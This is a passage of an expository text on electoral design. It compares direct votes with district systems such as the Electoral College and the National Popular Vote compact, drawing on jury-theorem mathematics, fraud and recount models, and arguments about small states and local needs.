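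After the November 2026 elections, National Popular Vote pointed to five states where Democrats had won the governorship and both houses of the legislature: Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Arizona. Together they have 61 electoral votes, and the compact needs 48 more to reach 270. It could get there in 2027 even if one of Wisconsin, Nevada or Arizona did not join, but it would need both Pennsylvania and Michigan.

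Membership is partisan. Kamala Harris carried every member in 2024, and New Hampshire is the only state she carried that hasn't joined. Polls show a similar division. De Mouzon and colleagues cite Gallup surveys in which Republican support for a popular vote fell from 54 percent in 2011 to 19 percent just after Trump's victory in 2016. Neither pattern would be likely if states were acting mainly on the gains in Kikuchi and Koriyama's model.

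The compact's legality is unsettled. Supporters argue that it is legal because state legislatures have the power to decide how to appoint electors. But Article I of the Constitution forbids states to make compacts with one another without the consent of Congress. The Supreme Court has read this as covering only agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government, and the two sides disagree about whether this one does. The Heritage Foundation argues that only an amendment can change the Electoral College. The compact has never taken effect, so the courts have not yet had to decide.

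Members might also break their promise. In 2024 an active compact would have required all the current members to give their electors to Trump, although Harris carried every one. The compact delays any withdrawal made in the last six months of a presidential term until the next president has qualified for office, but a court would have to enforce this under great pressure. Nicholas Miller, whose objections de Mouzon and colleagues discuss, adds that no official body declares a national winner. Each member's chief election official would therefore have to add up the other states' figures, and a dispute would be most likely in a very close election.

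### Regional and national compacts

De Mouzon and colleagues study what would happen if a compact took effect as soon as its members signed. They consider 51 states with equal populations and one electoral vote each. In a regional compact, the members pool their citizens' votes and give all their electors to the candidate who wins the pooled vote. A proposal from the 1990s would have joined New York and Texas in such a compact.

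Suppose $L$ states pool their votes and act as a bloc. Under coin-flip voting, where welfare rises with influence, each member citizen's chance of deciding the bloc's vote falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt L$, but a larger bloc is more likely to decide the election. The members do best with about $1.4\sqrt{51}$ states, or 10. By the paper's formulas, their citizens are then about 2.5 times as likely to be decisive as they were before pooling, while citizens of the other states are only a third as likely. Summed over all citizens, the chance of being decisive falls by about a quarter.

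With 26 or more states, the bloc decides every election. The total chance of being decisive is then proportional to $\sqrt L$, compared with about $\sqrt{2 \cdot 51/\pi}$ when the states vote separately. A regional compact therefore benefits the population as a whole only if

$$\frac{L}{51} \ge \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 64\%,$$

which takes 33 states. The chance of an inversion follows a similar path, rising from about 20 percent with no compact to over 30 percent with 13 members. The results are much the same when each state has its own random leaning, except that the inversion rate returns to its original level only with about 40 members.

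Such a compact wouldn't be stable, since other states could form rival blocs, and regions would then face the same dilemma as states. Even a compact of all 51 states could break down, because the members would gain by leaving one state out.

A national compact, whose members follow the vote of the whole country, has the opposite effect on outsiders. Citizens of non-member states influence the result twice, through their own state's electors and through the national total. In simulations, De Mouzon and colleagues find that even a compact with few members raises total welfare above its current level. But no state would start such a compact alone, because joining could change the outcome only by giving the state's votes to the candidate most of its own citizens had rejected. The real compact takes effect only once enough states have joined. This gives up the benefits of a small national compact,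 but the first members don't have to vote against their own majorities while other states wait.

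## District voting when there is a correct answer

In the elections discussed so far, voters want different things. But some groups vote on questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a defendant committed a crime or whether a patient has a disease. These voters share one aim and disagree only because some of them are mistaken. We can therefore judge a voting procedure by its accuracy, the probability that it gives the correct answer.

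### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Grofman, Owen and Feld list its premises:

- There are two options, and exactly one is correct.
- Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be the correct one.
- Every voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is above 1/2.
- The voters' judgments are independent of one another.
- The majority decides.

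Under the theorem, the accuracy of a majority vote rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time with three voters, 73.3 percent with nine and about 98 percent with 101. The share of correct votes settles near 60 percent as the group grows, so it is very unlikely to fall below half in a large group. If $p$ is below 1/2, accuracy falls toward zero instead.

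Under these premises, the option with more votes is always more likely to be correct. If $h$ voters choose one option and $k$ choose the other, the odds that the first is correct are $(p/q)^{h-k}$, where $q = 1-p$. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other rule makes fewer errors with the same votes than a direct majority vote, so districts can't improve on it unless one of the premises fails.

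### Nine voters, in one group or three

With nine voters and $p = 0.6$, the direct vote is right if at least five voters are:

$$\sum_{j=5}^{9} \binom{9}{j}\, 0.6^j\, 0.4^{9-j} = 0.733.$$

Now divide the voters into three groups of three, with one vote per group. A group is right if two or three of its members are, which has probability $3 \cdot 0.6^2 \cdot 0.4 + 0.6^3 = 0.648$. The same formula applied to the groups gives the accuracy of the final result:

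$$3 \cdot 0.648^2 \cdot 0.352 + 0.648^3 = 0.716.$$

Grouping can change the result only if the nine voters split five to four. The four win if they have two votes in each of two groups and none in the third. There are three ways to choose the third group and three ways to place the two votes within each of the other groups, so this happens in 27 of the 126 possible arrangements.

Sometimes the four are right and the groups correct the majority's mistake, which has probability $27p^4q^5$, or 3.6 percent. More often the five are right and the groups spoil a correct result, which has probability $27p^5q^4$, or 5.4 percent. The net loss is

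$$27\,(pq)^4\,(p-q) = 0.018,$$

which is the difference between 73.3 and 71.6 percent, apart from rounding.

### Larger electorates

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) compares direct majorities with two-stage ones. With an odd number of equal groups, each of odd size, the direct vote is more accurate whenever $p$ is between 1/2 and 1. The reason is the same as in the nine-voter argument. Switching every vote in a set where the groups overrule a correct majority gives a set where they overrule a mistaken one. The original set is more likely because it contains more correct votes.

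*Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) extends the result to any number of stages. For example, 27 voters with $p = 0.6$ are right 85.5 percent of the time in a direct vote. If they vote in nine groups of three, the nine decisions are combined by majority vote in threes, and the resulting three decisions are combined the same way, the final decision is right 80.3 percent of the time.

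The jury theorem also holds for two-stage votes, which become more accurate as the electorate grows. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) credits this result to Boland. In a very large electorate of independent voters, direct and two-stage votes are both almost always right, so the choice between them hardly matters.

The loss is larger in close cases. The table shows 405 voters who are each right with probability 0.53.

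| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct vote | 88.7% |
| 3 groups of 135 | 85.2% |
| 27 groups of 15 | 83.9% |
| 135 groups of 3 | 85.3% |

Most of the loss comes from dividing the voters at all, and the number of groups matters less. We can estimate the loss when $p = 1/2 + x$ and $x$ is very small. A direct vote of $N$ people then has an accuracy of about $1/2 + x\sqrt{2N/\pi}$. With $l$ groups of $k$ voters, both large, the same approximation applies twice and gives

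$$\frac12 + x\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{2l}{\pi}} = \frac12 + x\,\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{N}.$$

This equals the accuracy of a direct vote with $2N/\pi$ people, or 64 percent of the electorate. On a very difficult question, voting in districts therefore reduces accuracy about as much as ignoring a random 36 percent of the voters.

Böttcher and Kernell cite Sven Berg's 1997 result that many small groups are more accurate than a few large ones when the number of groups and their size are swapped. For example, 135 groups of 3 are more accurate than 3 groups of 135. Böttcher and Kernell prove that, in large electorates, accuracy is lowest when the number of groups equals the number of voters in each, contrary to some researchers' conclusion that more groups are always better. Making the two numbers equal also minimizes the votes needed to win. With 81 voters, 25 votes can win in nine groups of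 nine, compared with 28 in three groups of 27.

In *Collective decision making in hierarchies*, Berg and Paroush (1998) weigh the loss of accuracy against savings in time and other costs. In *On Small Coalitions, Hierarchic Decision Making, and Collective Competence*, Berg (2000) gives formulas for the loss or gain from grouping voters. For 405 voters, a loss of three to five percentage points might be worth accepting if a joint meeting would be expensive. But if the groups can report their vote counts, the votes can be added up without a meeting, so deciding in two stages saves little.

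Even when voters are independent, districts can help if the people who are more often right are less likely to vote. Böttcher and Kernell give an example with three groups of five. In two groups only three people vote, and each is right with probability $p$. In the third group all five vote, and each is right with probability $1-p$. At $p = 0.9$, a direct vote of the 11 is right 68 percent of the time, and one vote per group is right 95 percent of the time, because each group has the same weight however many of its members vote. This advantage disappears if the better-informed people vote more often.

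### When voters share information

Independence is the hardest premise to defend. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their judgments independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points to common causes, such as shared witness reports or a shared way of framing a problem. Evidence that misleads one voter probably misleads others too.

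Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, study this problem in animal groups, such as fish schools that contain smaller clusters. In their model, each individual relies on one of two sources:

- **Private information.** Each individual gets a separate signal, which is right with probability 0.65 in their main example. An individual uses it with probability 0.6.
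- **Shared information.** Everyone who uses it gets the same signal, which is right with probability 0.5. An individual uses it with probability 0.4.

If the shared signal is right, each individual votes correctly with probability $0.6 \times 0.65 + 0.4 = 0.79$. If it is wrong, only those who rely on private information can vote correctly, so the probability is $0.6 \times 0.65 = 0.39$. The table applies these two probabilities to a group of 51.

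| Who decides | Accuracy if shared signal is right | Accuracy if shared signal is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One individual | 79.0% | 39.0% | 59.0% |
| Direct vote of 5 | 93.4% | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| Direct vote of all 51 | 100.0% | 5.5% | 52.7% |
| 17 groups of 3 | 100.0% | 8.1% | 54.1% |
| Six groups of 7 and one of 9 | 100.0% | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| Six groups of 1 and one of 45 | 98.0% | 18.4% | 58.2% |

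A large direct vote does badly because it almost always follows the shared signal, which is no better than a coin flip. Dividing the voters into districts makes the result less predictable. This does almost no harm when the shared signal is right, because the correct side has such a large lead. The mistaken side's lead is smaller when the signal is wrong, so districts overturn it more often, and most of the results they change are corrections.

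The last row is the best arrangement that Kao and Couzin found for this example. It gives 45 individuals a single vote between them, so it is more like polling a small sample than voting by ordinary districts. They measure its effect by the effective group size, the size of a group that would be equally accurate in a direct vote. Here that size is 18.4 instead of 51. Equal or nearly equal groups, which are more like real districts, gain less than two percentage points.

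Even the best arrangement is slightly less accurate than one randomly chosen individual, and clearly less accurate than a direct vote of five. Animals may have to stay in large groups for protection from predators. But people who know that a shared source is unreliable can ask fewer voters or seek independent evidence, both of which work better than drawing districts.

### When grouping helps

Grouping can help in this model only if a misleading shared signal puts most voters on the wrong side. If individuals used their private information 90 percent of the time, each would be right with probability 0.585 even when the shared signal was wrong. The majority would then usually be right whether the shared signal was right or wrong, so overruling it would lower accuracy.

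For the groups to help, the shared signal must also be wrong often enough. With nine voters in three groups, the earlier formula gives a loss of 1.2 points when the signal is right and a gain of 1.9 points when it is wrong, so the groups help only if the signal is wrong more than about 38 percent of the time. With 51 voters in groups of three, the groups help even if the signal is wrong once in 100 decisions, but the gain is only about 0.02 points.

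Kao and Couzin find that dividing $N$ voters into about $\sqrt N$ equal groups often gives the highest accuracy across many versions of the model. But when voters are independent, the same number of groups gives the lowest accuracy.

The accuracy of a vote depends as much on how voters come to agree as on how often they agree. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a model in which all voters occasionally copy one common judgment at once and otherwise judge independently. This model can have the same average accuracy per voter (59 percent) and the same correlation between any two voters (about 0.17) as Kao and Couzin's example. A direct vote of 51 people is then right 85 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent in their example. Dividing the voters into districts only lowers this accuracy, because it changes nothing when everyone copies the common judgment and makes the result less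 accurate when voters judge independently. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites a general result of this kind by Serguei Kaniovski. Evidence of correlated errors is therefore not enough to justify districts.

The result also changes if each district has its own source of information. Suppose districts of nine, three and three people all repeat what their local newspaper reports, and each paper is independently right 60 percent of the time. In a direct vote the largest district always wins, so accuracy is 60 percent. With one vote per district, accuracy rises to 64.8 percent because each paper's report counts once, however many people repeat it. Weighting the districts by population would remove the gain. Kao and Couzin leave open how groups perform when information is partly local.

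Dividing voters into groups may have a further advantage if members can adapt to their group. In the simulations of *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026), the way individuals form opinions evolves, and two-stage voting is most accurate with an intermediate number of groups. This result is more relevant to building a team than to dividing an existing electorate, whose members did not form their opinions to suit their district.

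### Juries, expert panels and electorates

**Juries** come closest to deciding a question with a correct answer, since the defendant either committed the crime or didn't. But jurors all hear the same evidence, so their judgments are not independent, and adding jurors can't correct for a convincing witness who lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the jury theorem that allows for shared evidence. In this version, accuracy still rises as the jury grows, but only up to the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

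Jurors may also have a reason not to vote as they believe. In a jury of nine, one juror's vote matters only if the others split four to four. A juror who leans toward guilt might reason that four competent colleagues must then favour innocence, and vote to acquit. If everyone reasoned this way, the jury would acquit a defendant whom all nine believed guilty. This outcome isn't stable, because each juror assumes that the others vote sincerely.

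Questions put to **expert panels** often have a correct answer too, and the members do better than chance on ordinary questions in their field. But they share training and data, which makes their judgments less independent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that people who decide separately still tend to use similar information or process it in similar ways. Independence is most plausible when experts produce new evidence, as when several doctors each run their own test. Even then, something unusual about the patient could make every test wrong.

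National electorates are large enough for the theorem to work, but they satisfy its premises least clearly. Millions of voters rely on the same news reports, so a misleading one can affect a large share of them. It is also often unclear what question voters are answering. In a presidential election, they might be judging which candidate would best serve the public good or saying which one they prefer, and the theorem applies only to the first. Referendums on factual predictions would fit better, but most referendums also involve values.

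The premises of independence and competence are hard to defend together. We can treat votes as independent if we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, including the evidence. But some of the situations we then consider are misleading, and most voters in them are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between the two premises.

### Why the result doesn't extend to conflicts of interest

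When there is a correct answer, a majority can be wrong even though it wants that answer chosen. If the groups overrule it and get the answer right, everyone benefits, including the overruled majority. With nine independent voters and $p = 0.6$, a majority of five to four is right only 60 percent of the time, so overruling it lowers the chance of a correct decision from 60 to 40 percent.

In a conflict of interest, five people might want one thing and four another. If they all know their own interests and care equally about the outcome, overruling the majority always lowers social welfare, because the groups have no shared error to correct.

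The two cases overlap if voters are unsure what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses models in which each voter tries to judge only their own interest, and a majority vote can still pick the option that is better for most people. If a false report misled many voters about their own interests, voting in groups could sometimes correct the result, as in Kao and Couzin's model, but only if the report were the main reason for the majority's choice. Voting in groups would also overrule majorities that had judged their interests correctly.

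Conflicts of interest also give parties a reason to gerrymander. Böttcher and Kernell suggest that gerrymandering may be easiest when the number of groups is close to the number of voters in each, which is often the best arrangement in Kao and Couzin's model.

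## Arguments for keeping districts, tested

Most defenders of districts argue that a two-stage count changes how candidates, officials and member states behave, not that it measures opinion better than a direct vote. Calculations based on a fixed set of votes leave out these changes. The defenders' examples come mainly from the Electoral College.

### Broad support

Posner (2012), in *In Defense of the Electoral College*, says a president needs appeal in more than one region to win. No region has enough electoral votes to elect a president alone, and a candidate gains nothing from a bigger majority in a safe state, so candidates must seek support elsewhere. He adds that people in other regions would not see a purely regional president as theirs. Smith (2020), in *How the Electoral College Protects and Nurtures Our Republic*, goes further and says a winning coalition must be "broad, moderate,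 and respectful of minorities".

No region can elect a president alone under the Electoral College, and none could in a direct vote either. The South, the largest of the four census regions, has 199 electoral votes, and a candidate needs 270. It has under 40 percent of the population, so even unanimous support there would fall short of half the national vote.

Posner is also right that extra votes in a safe state are useless. Excess of Democracy (2016), a blog on election law, makes the same point by saying a candidate can't "run up the score". But districts also reduce the support that a candidate needs elsewhere, because narrow majorities in just over half the districts, or about a quarter of the voters, can win an election. Suppose a candidate's home region contains 40 percent of a country's equal districts, and the candidate gets 60 percent of the vote in each of them. That is 24 percent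 of the national vote. To win a direct vote against one opponent, the candidate needs another 26 percent, or about 43 percent of the voters outside the region. With districts, the candidate needs just over half the vote in just over a tenth of the country's districts, or about 8 percent of the voters outside the region.

Smith's own history shows how little regional spread a candidate needs to win the count. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with 39.8 percent of the vote and almost none in the South. Smith replies that Lincoln was still the most national of the four candidates. That is fair, but a direct plurality vote would have elected him too.

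"Broad" could also mean winning many states. Smith counts only three presidents who won without carrying a majority of them: James Garfield (who tied his opponent at 19 states each), John Kennedy and Jimmy Carter. But the rules don't require a majority of states, and the 12 largest now have 281 electoral votes, enough to win.

If "broad" means a large share of the vote, neither system sets a minimum. Smith warns that someone could win a national plurality vote with 25 or 30 percent. A runoff between the top two candidates would prevent that, but Posner thinks runoffs would complicate elections and counts avoiding them as an advantage of the Electoral College. The Electoral College's counting rule turned 43 percent of the vote into a clear electoral majority for both Richard Nixon in 1968 and Bill Clinton in 1992.

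Smith's best evidence is that the competitive states are varied. In 2016, the winner's margin was under 10 points in 17 states, including Maine, Texas, Iowa and Nevada. Among the 17 were three of the five states with the highest share of white voters and four of the five with the highest share of Hispanic voters. But the rules don't ensure that competitive states are representative, and campaigns concentrate on fewer than 17. A guide in the *Democracy Reform Primer Series* says that campaigns regularly ignore three out of four states. Smith answers that the list changes over time. In 1988, West Virginia looked safely Democratic and Vermont safely Republican, but by 2000 each had switched to the other party. Such shifts spread attention across more states over decades, but they don't help a state while campaigns are ignoring it.

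A country that wants geographic breadth can require it directly. Nigeria elects its president by a national vote, but the winner also needs at least a quarter of the vote in at least two thirds of the states. The double majority in the Council of the European Union works similarly.

Testing whether districts broaden support in practice would mean comparing how evenly winners' votes are spread across regions under each system. American elections alone can't show what candidates would have done under a different rule. Argentina and Finland both replaced an electoral college with a direct vote in the 1990s, but each has only a few elections to compare. There is more evidence on whether people feel that the president is theirs. Inversions, in which the winner of the popular vote loses, can also make people feel disregarded. In a 2019 Gallup survey cited by Geruso and colleagues, they were the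 most common major concern about the Electoral College.

### Fraud

A party can commit fraud most easily in states where it controls the local offices and few opponents are watching. Smith argues that the Electoral College makes such fraud pointless because the party would win those states anyway, while in a direct vote every false ballot would count. *Every Vote Equal* objects that when a few votes can decide all of a state's electoral votes, the national result becomes extremely sensitive to fraud. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Electoral College and Election Fraud*, answer that the most valuable votes, those in closely divided states, are also the hardest to steal because both parties hold office there.

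In one example, three equal states normally give the right-wing party 30, 50 and 70 percent of the vote. This year it does 6 points worse in each, so it loses the middle state and the election. To falsify a vote, the party needs three randomly chosen people who all support it, and even then it succeeds only 70 percent of the time.

- **With districts**, it must change 6 percent of the votes in the middle state. It can change $0.7 \times 0.44^3$, or 5.96 percent, which is just too few.
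- **In a direct vote**, it can use its best state, where it must change 18 percent of the votes to move the national total by 6 percent. It can change $0.7 \times 0.64^3$, or 18.35 percent, which is just enough.

In this example, districts prevent a theft only if the party's shortfall is between about 6 and 7.7 points. If the shortfall were slightly under 6 points, the party could steal the election under either system, and with districts it would need to falsify only a third as many votes. If the shortfall were above about 7.7 points, the party could not steal the election under either system, even by cheating in all three states.

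Egorov and Sonin's full model also limits how many votes a party can afford to falsify. Let $s$ be the amount by which the losing party falls short of half the national vote. With many states, it can find enough votes to take the median state only if

$$s < \lambda\sigma\left(\tfrac12 - s\right)^k .$$

Here $k$ is the number of people in a precinct who must cooperate, $\sigma$ is the probability that they do so if they all support the party, and $\lambda$ is the largest share of a precinct's votes that they can change without being caught. In a direct vote, the party can carry out the fraud only if $s < \mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of all votes it has the resources to change. Districts deter fraud over a wider range of results than a direct vote does if the limit on $s$ in the median state is lower than $\mu$.

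With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the limit in the median state is about 0.6 percent. In an electorate of 150 million, districts would then protect better than a direct vote only if a party had the resources to falsify more than about 900,000 votes. These parameter values aren't estimates, and different ones would change the figure a great deal. Egorov and Sonin think the direct vote does better where parties could find votes to steal but lack the resources to organise the theft.

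In the model, local officials count the votes under both systems, as they would under the interstate compact. A national election authority could change the comparison, though Egorov and Sonin warn that it would need great power.

Those who argue that districts discourage fraud acknowledge that their theory is hard to test, since few countries elect a powerful president other than by popular vote. Investigations found no compelling evidence of systematic fraud in the American elections of 2016 and 2020, which fits the theory but could also be explained by honest officials under any system. The disputed election of 1876, with credible allegations of decisive fraud in South Carolina, shows that districts don't always prevent it. Elections for governor and senator, which are direct votes within each state, could provide a partial test. If the theory is right, fraud in those contests should be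 concentrated in party strongholds, while fraud in presidential contests on the same ballot should not be worth committing in safe states.

### Random errors

Some counting errors favour no candidate, such as when a machine misreads a ballot or a clerk puts it on the wrong pile. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, asks how often such errors would change the winner if every voter chose by flipping a fair coin and each vote had a 1 percent chance of being counted for the wrong side.

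Write votes as +1 and −1. The intended and recorded votes agree 99 percent of the time, so their correlation is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. In a large electorate, the intended and recorded margins are jointly close to normal and have the same correlation. The formula used earlier for inversions gives the probability that they have opposite signs:

$$\frac{\arccos 0.98}{\pi} \approx 6.4\%.$$

With districts, the errors change the winner in 6.4 percent of districts. The intended and recorded district results therefore have a correlation of $1 - 2 \times 0.064 \approx 0.872$. If there are many large districts of equal weight, the same formula applies again to the count of districts:

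$$\frac{\arccos 0.872}{\pi} \approx 16.3\%.$$

More accurate machines reduce the probability of a wrong winner by a larger factor in a direct vote than with districts. If the error rate is a small number $\varepsilon$, this probability is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in a direct vote and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ with districts. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent lowers the probability to 0.6 percent in a direct vote, but only to 5.1 percent with districts.

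No other arrangement of districts can do noticeably better than the direct vote at this. Among methods that favour neither side and give no voter much influence, none can be noticeably more stable than majority rule in a large electorate. Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved this in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*. Gil Kalai had conjectured a special case, as *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) notes. The condition on influence is necessary because a dictator's choice would go wrong only 1 percent of the time. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) shows that majority rule is also the most stable method when an opponent chooses which votes to corrupt. This doesn't refute Egorov and Sonin, because in their model some votes are much easier to corrupt than others.

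These probabilities apply only to a tied electorate, but the 2000 election shows the same effect in practice. Florida counted about 6 million votes. If 1 percent of them had gone to the wrong side at random, most of the errors would have cancelled out, typically leaving a net effect of about 490 votes. A true lead of 537 votes, George W. Bush's official margin, would have disappeared about one time in seven. Nationwide, the typical net effect would have been about 2,000 votes, far too few to threaten Al Gore's lead of more than half a million.

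### Recounts

Posner's main worry about a direct vote is that lawyers would search for votes in many states after a close result, whereas the 2000 dispute involved only Florida. He expects disputes to be rarer under the Electoral College because it magnifies the winner's lead. In 2012, Barack Obama won 51.3 percent of the two-party vote but 61.7 percent of the electors. However, a large lead in electors can depend on very few votes, as Biden's did in 2020.

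Geruso and Spears (2020), in *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College*, show that more separate contests don't necessarily produce more close results, though many reformers assume they must. They consider three states with 1,000 voters each, in which Republicans expect 51 percent of the vote overall. Each state's result varies independently around its expected value, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

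| Expected Republican share in each state | Votes that would reverse the result, with districts | Votes that would reverse the result, direct vote |
|---|---|---|
| 35%, 53%, 65% | 47 | 73 |
| 20%, 63%, 70% | 130 | 73 |

The figures are averages. Districts make elections closer on the first map because the middle state is competitive, and less close on the second because it isn't. The United States resembles the first map. In three models of recent presidential elections, there is at least an 18 percent chance that 150,000 votes or fewer in a single state decide the result, and a 5 to 6 percent chance that 15,000 do.

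Geruso and Spears use elections for governor and senator as a comparison. Even if they assume that each of these contests is tied on average, only about 0.4 percent end within 0.1 percent of the vote, a margin equal to 150,000 votes in a national election. For national results to be as close as those in the Electoral College, they would have to cluster so tightly around a tie that a candidate would practically never win more than 50.5 percent.

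This comparison somewhat overstates the difference for recounts, because a recount of more ballots can move more votes. A margin of 15,000 votes in a state that casts 5 million is 0.3 percent. If national results were centred on a tie with a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly the spread in the modern model, the national margin would be within 0.3 percent about 4 percent of the time. The two systems therefore carry similar risks if disputable votes grow in proportion to ballots, but the direct vote is much safer if errors are independent and mostly cancel out. Comparing how far past statewide recounts moved the margin in states of different sizes could show which assumption is closer to the truth. Posner is surely right that a national recount would be a bigger undertaking than one in Florida.

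### Small members and the decision to join

A federation may not be possible unless its districts have guaranteed weight. Small members fear that larger ones will outvote them on everything, so they join only if the rules give them more influence than their populations would. Calculations of efficient weights can't account for this because they assume the members have already joined.

Suppose two large countries with 10 million people each and a small one with 1 million are considering a union. The table gives an invented value per person for each arrangement, where the small country gets 0 if it stays out.

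| Arrangement | Per person, large countries | Per person, small country | Total, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union with a direct vote | 10 | −2 | 198 |
| Union with guaranteed weight | 9.5 | 6 | 196 |
| The small country stays out | 9 | 0 | 180 |

The direct vote has the highest total, but the small country would refuse it, so guaranteed weight is the best arrangement that all three would accept. This depends on how much the small country's membership is worth to the others. If they lost only 0.1 per person from its absence, instead of 1, they would do better without it.

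The argument has historical support. Delaware's delegates came to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 with orders not to give up the states' equal vote. But the main concession to small states was the Senate. Amar (2016), in *Ten questions, and answers, about the electoral college*, says the framers designed Congress to balance large and small states, and that the Electoral College was "not really" designed to do so. Excess of Democracy disagrees, arguing that the minimum of three electors per state guaranteed small states a meaningful say.

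Whatever the intention, winner-take-all favors large states. A narrow win brings far more electors in a large state than in a small one, so Posner argues that the Electoral College restores some of the influence large states lose in the Senate. Excess of Democracy notes that the smallest states differ widely in their party loyalties. Giving them all extra weight protects them as a group only on questions that divide small states from large ones.

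The federation's age matters too. An American state can't legally secede, so the threat of leaving no longer justifies its extra electors. A defender could reply that the founding bargain was a promise, and that small countries won't trust such promises if large ones withdraw them once everyone has joined. That is a stronger reason to require the members' consent for changes to the rules than to rule out changes altogether. Members can still leave the European Union, so the threat remains real there.

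The best evidence would come from accession negotiations in which a country refused to join, or threatened to, because of its voting weight. European experience suggests that weight is only one consideration. Luxembourg stayed in the EU's predecessor despite the powerless vote described earlier, though it could veto matters that required unanimity. Britain, the only country to have left the EU, was one of its largest members. A few such cases can show that extra weight isn't always necessary, but they can't show how often a federation would have failed without it.

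### Local needs

Districts are also supposed to give politicians a reason to learn what different places need. Smith notes that Oklahoma City has oil wells while downtown Washington has none, and says a president should have to campaign all across such a varied country. EDSITEment's *A Defense of the Electoral College* predicts that a direct vote would draw campaigns to the cities and alienate small towns and rural states such as Iowa, Wyoming and Alaska.

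The argument assumes that politicians court the voters who can change the result, and that with districts such voters live everywhere. The evidence supports only the first assumption. *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections* (Strömberg, 2002) models how candidates should divide their time and finds that they should concentrate on states that have very close races and are likely to decide the national result. *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (Strömberg, 2008) reports a correlation of 0.9 between the model's predictions and actual campaign visits across states in 2000 and 2004. Wyoming and Oklahoma are safe Republican states, so candidates now have little reason to visit them.

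Grofman and Feld's *Thinking About the Political Impacts of Electoral College* lists a related objection, that issues important to voters in competitive states get too much attention. Posner welcomes this because he thinks voters in these states follow the campaign more closely and are therefore the most thoughtful, so they should decide the election. But they are better informed partly because the candidates campaign there, and under a direct vote other voters would get that information too.

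Campaign visits matter less than policy, where the bias seems smaller but still considerable. Ma and McLaren estimate from US trade policy that a voter outside the swing states counts 77 percent as much in the political process as a voter inside them. At that rate, a policy could go ahead even if voters in other states lost up to 1.3 times what swing-state voters gained.

Targeting can also crowd out projects that benefit everyone. *The Provision of Public Goods Under Alternative Electoral Incentives* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2002) models an election in which each voter has one unit of money. A candidate can promise to spend all of it on a public good worth $G$ to every voter, or to take it from some voters and give it to others. In a direct vote, a candidate who offers transfers has to win over just over half the voters and can give them almost 2 each, so transfers can beat the public good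 only if $G$ is below 2. With districts, the candidate needs only about a quarter of the voters and can give them almost 4 each. Transfers can therefore defeat a public good worth three times its cost in a district election, but not in a direct vote.

The model counts local projects as transfers that are worth only what they cost. The defenders' best reply is that targeting a bridge or a hospital is not a waste if it is worth much more than that to its district. The model also assumes that candidates can direct money very precisely and that voters care about nothing else. Lizzeri and Persico cite a study of countries around 1990 by Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, which found only weak support for the prediction that majoritarian elections lead to fewer public goods.

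The case for local service is stronger in a legislature, because every district has its own member, who depends on its voters. The danger is overspending. Suppose each of 100 districts can have a project that costs 100 and is worth 10 to its residents. If national taxes pay for the projects, each district pays only 1 toward any one of them, so every member wants one for their own district. If all the members succeed, each district pays 100 for something worth 10. Lizzeri and Persico point out that candidates who run nationally have less reason to support such projects, because they also lose votes in the districts that pay.

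Having a local member doesn't guarantee that every group in the district gets attention. *Distributive Politics, Representation, and Redistricting* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2026) models districts that contain minority Democrats, other Democrats and Republicans. Candidates compete in a Democratic primary and then in a general election, and promise each group a share of the district's budget. Voters care about both these benefits and who represents them.

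If the candidates stay the same, minority voters receive more benefits when they are concentrated in a few districts if they have little electoral leverage, and when they are spread out if their votes can decide close contests. But concentration may also help them elect a minority candidate, so they can get the representative they want and receive less money. Changing the map can also change which candidates face each other, and in competitive districts this may reverse the effect on benefits.

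Groll and O'Halloran assume that every district expects an equal share of the state's budget, so their model can't show whether districts serve local needs better than a direct vote. A change of electoral system could provide a test. For example, researchers could compare spending in New Zealand's formerly safe and formerly competitive districts before and after the country moved to proportional representation in 1996. They would also need to measure what the spending was worth to residents, because spending more in a district doesn't necessarily serve its needs better.
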